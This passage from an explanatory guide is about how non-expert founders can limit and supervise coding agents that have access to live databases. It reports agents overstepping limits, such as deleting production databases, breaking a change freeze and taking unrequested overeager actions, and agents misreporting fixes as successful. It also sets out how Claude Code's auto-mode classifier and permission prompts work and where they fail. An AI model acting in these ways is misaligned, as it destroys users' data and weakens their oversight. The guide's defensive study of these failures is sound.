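Read-only access is not always available. Datta (2026) writes in *Railway's security incident* that the database company Prisma cannot restrict its database passwords to reading. Where the provider does offer a read-only login, the founder must still make sure the agent cannot find the ordinary password in the service's settings.

Narrow, short-lived tokens let the agent do more of the work itself. A project token for staging would let it deploy and test there without being able to touch the live bookings. The founder has to choose the right token, replace it when it expires, and avoid switching to an account token when something fails. Expiry makes forgotten tokens less dangerous, and an expired domain token would have been useless to the agent at PocketOS. But expiry gives little protection during a session, because an agent can do damage in nine seconds, long before a one-hour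 token expires.

OAuth makes the choice easier, because the founder picks projects from a list. This is how agents connect to Railway's remote tool server, which offers them a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab wrote that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only of actions that go through the server. An agent on the founder's laptop might still find another token in a file.

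A founder needs the least knowledge when a managed platform sets the agent's limits. Railway's own agent, for example, works with a specific set of tools and prepares destructive actions for the user to review before they take effect. But the founder has to trust limits they cannot inspect. PocketOS was already using a managed platform, and the protection in the platform's dashboard did not extend to its API.

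The platform can also become a single point of failure. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway and decrypted some of the settings its customers had stored there. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85% of the total. Such settings often contain database passwords and keys to other services. Datta reports that Railway cancelled all API and project tokens created before the incident and published guides to replacing the other credentials. A non-expert would find it hard to replace them quickly, and might have to give the agent broad access to do it.

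Keeping the agent on staging slows work down, but that is probably acceptable for a service with 40 bookings a day. The founder could run the agent on a separate machine with a project token for staging, and release new versions from the dashboard. When something breaks in production, they could copy the relevant part of the log to the agent, leaving out customers' details. For the occasional repair to the live system, they could first export the bookings to a place no agent can reach, then use the platform's own agent, which prepares destructive changes for review.

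The founder should also delete old account tokens (at Railway, deleted tokens stop working immediately) and sign out of the hosting provider's command-line tool on any machine the agent uses. They can then test the restrictions by asking the agent to add one clearly marked test booking to the live database. If the booking appears, the agent still has access that the founder overlooked.

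## Telling the agent what to do

Once an agent can access the live database, even for a single repair, the wording of a request matters a lot. Suppose the founder of the booking company finds the calendar slow and types "clean up the old booking data". The agent could delete last year's appointments, merge duplicates or move cancelled bookings to an archive. It also has to work out which bookings count as old and which database they are in.

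A safe instruction specifies the action, the exact object, and how far the effects may reach. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar list from an access-control model published by NIST, the US standards institute. In that model, a system decides whether to allow a request based on who is asking, what they want to do, to which object, and in what environment. For the founder's agent, the environment is either staging or production.

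### What non-experts leave out

The founder's request loosely names an action but doesn't specify which data to act on or how far the action may extend, because the founder doesn't see that there is anything to decide. The founder sees one company calendar in the browser, so "the booking data" sounds exact, but the agent may find one table of bookings in production, another in staging and an exported copy from last spring. The founder also can't rule out an effect they have never heard of. In many databases, for example, deleting a customer can automatically delete all of that customer's bookings.

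The closest evidence on how non-experts word requests is about coding. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers were less likely than novice or professional developers to say they give the AI detailed context, such as data and examples. They were also more likely to let it generate most of the code with little intervention. *RealSWE* (2026), a study of realistic requests to coding agents, suggests that users may omit useful information because they don't recognise its value or because they haven't decided what they want.

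The evidence from real sessions is more favourable. Baumann and colleagues sorted their open-source developers' sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. This type was the most common even in vibe-coding sessions, at 36.7%. Users can make up for an imprecise request by correcting the agent while it writes code, but a correction is too late once the agent has deleted the bookings.

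### How agents handle vague instructions

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to measure what agents do with incomplete instructions. It has 69 families of routine operating tasks, such as restarting a deployment or shortening the time a system keeps its logs. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

Each family of prompts began with one complete instruction written by hand, which was then varied by template. The templates combined four levels of clarity about the action, four about the object, and two levels of stakes, giving 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in all. The instructions that were clearest about the object named a unique one, while vaguer versions used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several. The system stayed the same throughout, so differences in behaviour within a family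 came from the wording.

Five combinations of agent program and model worked through the prompts. A scoring program compared the system before and after each run, so an agent's own report of success did not affect its score. A run was a safe success only if the agent took the intended action on the intended object and went no further. If it acted in any other way, it had crossed a boundary by changing the wrong object, doing something broader or more destructive than the task needed, or both.

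| Agent program and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% |

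These are shares of all runs. In most of the rest, the agent stopped with a plan or a trial run, or said nothing useful. In the runs where the agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and crossed the most boundaries, because it acted in 83% of its runs.

Vague instructions caused the most harm when they were vague about the object. When the agent acted on an instruction that named a unique object, it changed a wrong one 9.6% of the time. With the vaguest object descriptions, this rose to 75.1%, and safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action had a weaker effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often recover from a loosely worded action if only one object fits. When several fit, agents tended to pick a plausible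 one and go ahead.

Signs that the stakes were high barely affected how often agents acted or how safely they did so. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained system and in 64.0% when it concerned a shared or production one. Acting about as often in production isn't a fault in itself, since a complete instruction should be carried out there too. But when agents did act, they succeeded safely in 42.4% of runs on contained systems and 43.0% on shared or production ones. On this evidence, a founder who mentions that customers depend on the database can't count on the agent to be more careful.

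Overly broad actions were most common in tasks close to the running service. They occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the other task categories. Many parts of a service share the settings involved in these tasks, so a change meant for one part can affect the others. A founder who asks an agent to "make the site faster" is asking for this kind of work.

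These rates don't predict how often agents damage real companies. The agents worked in sealed containers, with imitations of the heavier services and confirmations switched off, so nobody could stop a bad command. Templates produced the vague wordings, and real novices may be vague in other ways, such as by describing a symptom without naming an action. Several of the models were small, inexpensive versions, and stronger ones have come out since. The difference between clearly and vaguely named objects is more reliable than any single rate, because only the wording changed.

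### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do the job it was given and then do more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these additions "overeager actions" in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but another held the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords as well.

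The researchers also wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent had permission to do. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the share of runs with overeager actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. It is encouraging for operators that a short statement of limits prevented most of the overreach, but this also means that tests that state the limits hide the behaviour researchers want to measure. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks.

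The program around the model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found nearly the opposite. OpenHands was the worst of the four agent programs it tested, with overeager actions in an average of 36.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% across all 10,000 runs and five models. When asked to move an old database to a new structure, all four programs copied live passwords into files, although the request hadn't mentioned passwords.

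SNARE steers its runs towards the tasks that most often provoke overreach and adds wording that encourages it. It also counts any unrequested new or missing file as overreach, even one the user would have accepted, so one in five is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. OpenHands did best in one study and worst in the other, so a founder can't choose a safe agent from either ranking.

### The live database mistaken for a test one

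On 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which summarises the developer's report. One article it lists says the developer called themselves a "vibe coder".

The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems with the site's structure and content on its own. The agent then used a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command required a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the address of the live one.

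Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on the company's blog. The wipe erased all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the structure from out-of-date files, so two tables disappeared. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

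The developer had given the agent a broad task and, as far as Antipov reports, no limit on what could happen to the live database. Anyone could write a limit such as "Nothing in the live database may be deleted," but it might not have helped, because the command looks like a harmless comparison and the agent treated the live database as a disposable one. A better rule would be to create a new, empty database whenever a tool needs one to work in, but only someone who had heard of shadow databases would think to write it.

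Madden blames such losses on tools rather than agents, and says Prisma's new version no longer needs a shadow database. He is promoting that version, but his point is fair in this case, because a tool that couldn't wipe the database would have protected the developer whatever the instruction was.

Giving the agent only a symptom can go just as badly. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes trying to fix a problem with administrator access to an app using Google's coding agent, Antigravity. The user stopped the command and found the whole database empty. The agent said it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had accidentally deleted everything. Non-experts can often describe only a symptom, which leaves the agent to choose what to do, what to do it to and how far the change extends.

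### Rewriting "clean up the old booking data"

The founder can start by describing the result they want. The calendar should load faster, but the accountant still needs the old payments. So the founder replaces "clean up" with "move to the archive" and "old" with a date. The table lists everything the request needs and the kind of knowledge each addition requires.

| Addition | What it fixes | Knowledge needed |
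|---|---|---|
| Move the bookings to the archive and keep them all | Action | Business |
| Only appointments before 1 January 2025, by the date of the appointment | Object | Business |
| Leave out bookings with unpaid bills | Object | Business |
| Only the bookings table in the database called "bookings-live" | Object | Technical, though the founder can look up the name |
| Payments, customer records and later bookings stay exactly as they are | Reach | Business |
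| Do not let the database delete linked records in other tables | Reach | Technical |
| Make all the changes together, or none of them | Reach | Technical |
| Count the matching bookings first, and stop if there are more than 15,000 | Reach | Business |

The limit of 15,000 comes from simple arithmetic. If the company opened in January 2024 and takes 40 bookings a day, it can't have many more than 14,600 from that year. A higher count would mean the agent had the wrong dates or the wrong table. The complete instruction could read:

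> Move all bookings for appointments before 1 January 2025 to the archive, except those with unpaid bills. Go by the date of the appointment, not the date the customer booked. Keep every booking you move. Work only on the bookings table in the database called "bookings-live". Payments, customer records and later bookings must stay exactly as they are, so do not let the database delete any linked records. Make all the changes together, or none of them. Before you change anything, count the bookings that match and tell me the number. If it is over 15,000, stop.

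A founder could write most of this without help. The sentence about payments partly makes up for the founder not knowing about linked records, because it states the result that matters, whatever might cause the loss. Business knowledge can also help identify the right database. If staging holds only made-up bookings, the founder can tell the agent that the right database contains the appointment Mrs Jones made this morning.

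The requirement to make all the changes together is harder to replace. It prevents a half-finished job, such as 6,000 bookings removed from the calendar before they reach the archive. A founder who has never seen a database command fail halfway has little reason to think of this requirement.

An agent may disobey even a complete instruction. In UnderSpecBench, agents that acted went beyond the permitted scope 31.4% of the time even when the instruction named a unique object, although some of those instructions were vague in other ways. Agents can also violate explicit bans. One deleted a production database at the company SaaStr during a freeze on changes. The founder therefore still needs to limit the agent's access to anything they can't risk losing.

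### Having the agent ask questions

If the founder doesn't know what is missing, the agent could ask, but whether it does depends heavily on the product. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own program as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI's program gives the model a dedicated way to ask.

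Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, since they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. They asked hardly any more often when the stakes were high. Claude Code asked most often, in 63.1% of runs, at the second-vaguest wording of the action, but in only 49.6% at the vaguest. An agent may therefore be least reliable at asking when the founder's instructions are vaguest. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models given up to three attempts completed 75–89% of tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask for what was missing.

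The founder can tell the agent to ask before it changes anything, but then has to be able to answer its questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how much questions help when an agent is given an incomplete report of a software problem. They used 250 such reports, and a simulated user answered questions from the complete versions. The agent solved 22.4% of the problems without asking anything, 35.6% after questions written by GPT-5, and 41.6% when it had the complete report from the start. The questions closed most of that gap, although the simulated user could answer only about 37% of those GPT-5 asked.

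The researchers also trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. It did as well as GPT-5 while asking three questions per problem instead of five. A version trained without the reward for answerable questions reached a success rate of only 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated user could answer 34% of that version's questions, the same share as for the smaller GPT-5 nano, whose questions raised the success rate to 29.6%.

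A non-expert could probably answer fewer questions than the simulated user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the complete report contains the answer, and those reports come from people who use programming tools. Their examples of good questions include which version of Python the user has and what a test command prints. The founder could copy such details from a screen if the agent explained where to look, but couldn't tell whether they mattered.

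The founder can answer some technical questions better than any engineer if they are put in plain language. For example, "Should the deletion cascade to the payments table?" means "If I remove a booking, should the record of its payment disappear too?" The founder can ask the agent to phrase its questions in terms of customers, bookings and money, and to say what would happen after each answer. They can also tell it to leave the data alone whenever they answer "I don't know", which gives them time to ask the hosting provider's support staff.

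## Approving and interrupting the agent's actions

Even when the founder's instruction is complete, the agent chooses the commands. The founder can stop a bad command by refusing it at a permission prompt or by interrupting the agent, but only if they recognise it in time.

### What the founder sees in a prompt

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this mode for sensitive work.

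Suppose the booking company's agent is adding a phone number field to the database, and the prompt shows the command "make migrate". This command runs whatever steps the project lists under "migrate" in another file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for exactly this command, and it deleted three tables as well as updating the database.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products' approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but non-technical users typically can't. Even a programmer would have to open the Makefile to see what "make migrate" does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found problems with user review in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the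 prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Why approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But people also learn to stop reading prompts because so many are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the founder's prompts were similar, someone who approved 50 a day would see an irreversible action about every two and a half days, among more than 100 reversible ones.

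Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The survey answers are self-reported, so people probably review requests less carefully than they said.

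Many people end up turning off the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of the rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to argue that a system that requests approval for more actions can be less safe than one that requests it for fewer. Each request about a harmless action uses up attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous one later. This result comes from a calculation, not a study of real people, but it suggests that the founder should save their attention for a few decisions.

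### Prompts in plain language

If raw commands are the problem, describing actions in everyday words should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested prompts written this way, which named the data, person or amount involved. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and an airport trip. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

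One group approved or refused every action the agent proposed, and blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and blocked about 40%. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

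Even with clear wording, 12 of the 34 participants who reviewed every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Some approvals of unrequested actions may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 approved a call to confirm a flight, which they might have welcomed. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes and put nothing real at risk. Still, the participants understood what each action would do, which the founder often can't when an agent wants to change a server.

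### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's autonomy study also looked at how people's supervision changes as they use Claude Code more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and its next stop.

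Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, where newcomers check each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

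Anthropic measured experience by counting sessions, which doesn't measure technical expertise. After 750 sessions, the booking company's founder would be a very experienced user of Claude Code but might still be unable to read a database command. The founder would probably have learned to trust the agent, as others do, but may not have learned when to step in. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The founder can notice when the agent is stuck but will rarely have a technical correction to offer.

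Anthropic suggests that the shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It considers software unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. But a founder who can't read the code faces the same difficulty with much of software as people in those other fields.

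An operator also has to interrupt the agent before it does the damage, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Interrupting works better when an agent goes wrong slowly, such as when it is making its sixth attempt to patch the same error.

### The tests behind auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and has since extended the default to every plan. It explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

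The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

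The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
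|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands it missed.

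Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even at the start. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test system.

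The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than the founder would, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic did not split the results by technical skill, so the results don't show whether a skilled reviewer would have caught most of the commands or how much worse a non-expert would do. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment. An outside replication that recorded skill would be very useful.

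Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

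These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the safety system flags each kind. Suppose it flags 200 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 600 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then give about 13 harmful sessions with manual approval and 14 in auto mode, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. People also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for sensitive work, as Anthropic recommends, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm. Auto mode may be safer, but this comparison can't establish that.

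Other tests involved deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through instructions hidden in web pages and other material succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

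### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode immediately runs read-only actions and those the operator has already approved with a narrow rule. It also edits files inside the project without a check, because the operator can review the edits later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and the use of outside services.

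The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check would block the action, the classifier reasons through the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the booking company's agent deletes from a database that the founder never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it guessed. It also doesn't receive the output that might show real customers in that database.

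By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, changes to a live database's structure and mass deletions in cloud storage. It also blocks the agent from deleting a data store that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. The PocketOS deletion was of this kind, but it happened in a different program.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though the percentage is rough because the sample is small. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It could likewise treat the founder's "clean up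 the old booking data" as consent.

Vague requests seem to be a general weakness of auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests for operations work that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear, and found a miss rate far above 17%. These requests were harder than everyday ones, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But non-experts probably write more vague requests than engineers do.

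The classifier can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changed and has a model judge the result, harm fell to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% figure does not measure Anthropic's own classifier model, but any reviewer would struggle to tell what a tool does from its name.

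Reporting the effects of a command could help a non-expert even more than it helps an engineer. A founder who doesn't understand "make migrate" can still judge the message "this will delete three tables". However, Wu and colleagues' system can't undo changes to a remote service, so it wouldn't protect a database at a hosting provider unless the trial ran on a copy.

### When the decision comes back to the founder

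The founder still makes some decisions in auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way, but the founder can also approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The founder no longer sees most routine commands, and the ones that still need a decision are those the classifier flagged as dangerous. Someone who runs a live service will see these regularly, because the classifier's block list includes production deployments.

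Anthropic still advises careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineering post says that auto mode is no substitute for this review and may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The advice is sensible for an engineer, but the founder doesn't understand the commands, so they can read and approve them but can't properly review them.

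The founder might ask the agent to explain the command, but a persuasive explanation could lead them to approve an unsafe one. Anthropic keeps such explanations from the classifier, and the founder has less to check them against and is probably easier to persuade than the classifier. A second agent in a fresh session could give another opinion if it sees only the original request, the command and the files the command uses. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of practitioners said they use another tool or agent to check work. But the second agent may make the same mistake as the first, so its agreement is weak evidence that a command is safe.

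According to Anthropic, an approval message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous before the classifier will lift a block. This rule guards against careless consent, but a founder can satisfy it by copying the agent's own description into the chat without understanding it.

When the founder can't judge an action, the best default is to refuse it, because a delay usually does less harm than a deleted table. But a founder who always refuses can't release anything, so some decisions have to be presented in a form they can judge.

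### Approving plans and milestones

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project's code until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently give more thought to plans, which come once per task and describe the work in sentences. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more dangers, because someone may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

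Still, the founder can judge a plan much better than a command. If the agent plans to merge customers who share a phone number, the founder will remember the mother who books for her son. The founder can also require every plan to list in ordinary words what data will change, what will disappear and how to undo each step, and reject any plan that leaves one of these out.

The agent may depart from a plan after the founder approves it, so the plan is not a record of what the agent did, although the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated it as one. The first option on Claude Code's approval screen starts the work in auto mode, so the founder may see nothing more until the work ends.

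Check-ins at milestones fill some of that gap. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. It also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. The survey respondents were mostly veteran programmers, and both studies report preferences, which don't show that milestone check-ins prevent losses.

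For the booking company, the milestones can be points where the founder can answer a question about the work. If the agent is adding deposits to the booking page, it could stop after the plan, after the change works on staging, and before the release. On staging, the founder can try to book a haircut and check whether the page charges the right deposit. Before the release, they can confirm that it isn't Saturday morning and that there is a fresh backup.

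The founder can tell the agent "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block a deployment until the founder lifts the restriction. But in a long session the program may shorten the conversation and lose that message. An "ask" rule in the settings is more dependable, because it forces a prompt even in auto mode. The rule matches commands by how they are written, so it could miss a command written in an unusual way. Someone technical should set up the rule and test it.

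Hedwig, the agent that Shukla and colleagues built, decides when to check in with its user by learning from what the user approves and refuses. In a small test with simulated past decisions, it stopped for all four changes that, according to a judging model, a cautious developer would want to see. Claude Code, which was given written rules, stopped for two. A non-expert's approvals could mislead an agent that learns this way. If the founder approves five database changes because they can't tell what is wrong with them, the agent will learn to ask less often about database changes. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

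### Hiring an expert for rare, risky changes

The founder can't judge some changes however well the agent describes them, such as restructuring the live database, moving it to another provider or changing who can read customers' records. Professionals are wary of such actions too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were relatively comfortable letting an agent read things, but 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights and 23.4% would never let it delete files.

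The founder could pay an engineer to review these changes. If the company restructures its database four times a year and each review takes two hours, the engineer would work eight hours a year. The engineer would also come to each review fresh, without having approved 50 harmless commands that morning. This suggestion is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Experts also take shortcuts, particularly outside their own field, so the founder should look for someone who has run the same kind of database. Because an agent's summary is not enough, the reviewer needs to see the exact commands and the files they use, the result of a trial on staging, and the date of the last backup.

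The founder has to decide in advance which changes need this review, because under pressure changes will seem too urgent to wait for it. If the booking page is recording wrong times on a Saturday evening and no engineer is available, the founder can take the page offline and leave the agent's proposed repair to the live database unapproved until someone qualified has read it.

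## Checking what the agent did

When the agent finishes adding deposits to the booking page, it tells the founder that customers now pay a deposit when they book, that all the tests pass and that the new version is live. These claims come from the same agent that did the work. The founder can check the first one by booking a haircut, but that won't show what happened to the customer records or to last night's backup.

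### Faults that show and faults that don't

If the site goes down, the founder sees an error page and customers start phoning. Other faults change little or nothing on the screen.

| Fault | What the founder sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The site is down | An error page | Opening the site |
| Every free slot is an hour late | A normal-looking calendar | Comparing it with an appointment the founder knows |
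| The agent deleted real bookings as duplicates | A slightly emptier calendar | Counting the records before and after |
| Customers can read each other's bookings | A normal booking page | Signing in as a second customer |
| The nightly backup has never run | Nothing unusual | The date of the latest copy at the hosting provider |

A page that loads normally is evidence only against faults that would have changed how it loads or looks. Suppose the founder thinks there is a one in ten chance that the new version lets customers read each other's bookings. The page would load normally with or without that fault, so the founder's estimate should stay at about one in ten after seeing it.

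The Lovable applications that Grinstein described had a fault of this kind. In many such applications, the page in the customer's browser requests records directly from the database. The page requests only that customer's bookings, so it looks the same whether or not the database would refuse a request for someone else's. The applications' builders could have clicked through them for weeks without noticing the fault.

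Security faults seem to be common in vibe-coded software. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. A vulnerability can be anything from a minor weakness to an open database, so the figure doesn't show how many of the applications exposed customers' records. But with a rate that high, the founder shouldn't assume the booking service is free of vulnerabilities just because nobody has complained.

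Baumann and colleagues measured how fast such faults enter the code. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Commits from vibe-coding sessions introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. For an application of 20,000 lines, that would be about nine findings instead of two. Vibe-coded commits also removed existing faults, but only 0.08 per 1,000 lines.

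One rule produced a third of the findings. It concerns build scripts that fetch an outside tool by a label, which the tool's owner can later attach to different code. This is a real weakness, but it wouldn't let one customer read another's bookings. The 3.8 is also a simple ratio, so it may partly reflect the kind of code people give to agents. The sessions came from open-source developers, who could have read the code, so the rate for people who can't is still unknown.

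### How far to trust the agent's report

Baumann and colleagues write that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that errors are typically found only when users actively inspect the output. They give no figure for how often errors are found this way, but some of their other results are consistent with it. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. A model that classified users' prompts found that in roughly 46% of them, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

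People raised such objections in 74% of prompts about the visible parts of applications, the joint highest rate among 20 topics. Strong tastes about how a page looks may explain some of this. But people also object to what they can see, and a founder who can't see a fault in the database won't object to it.

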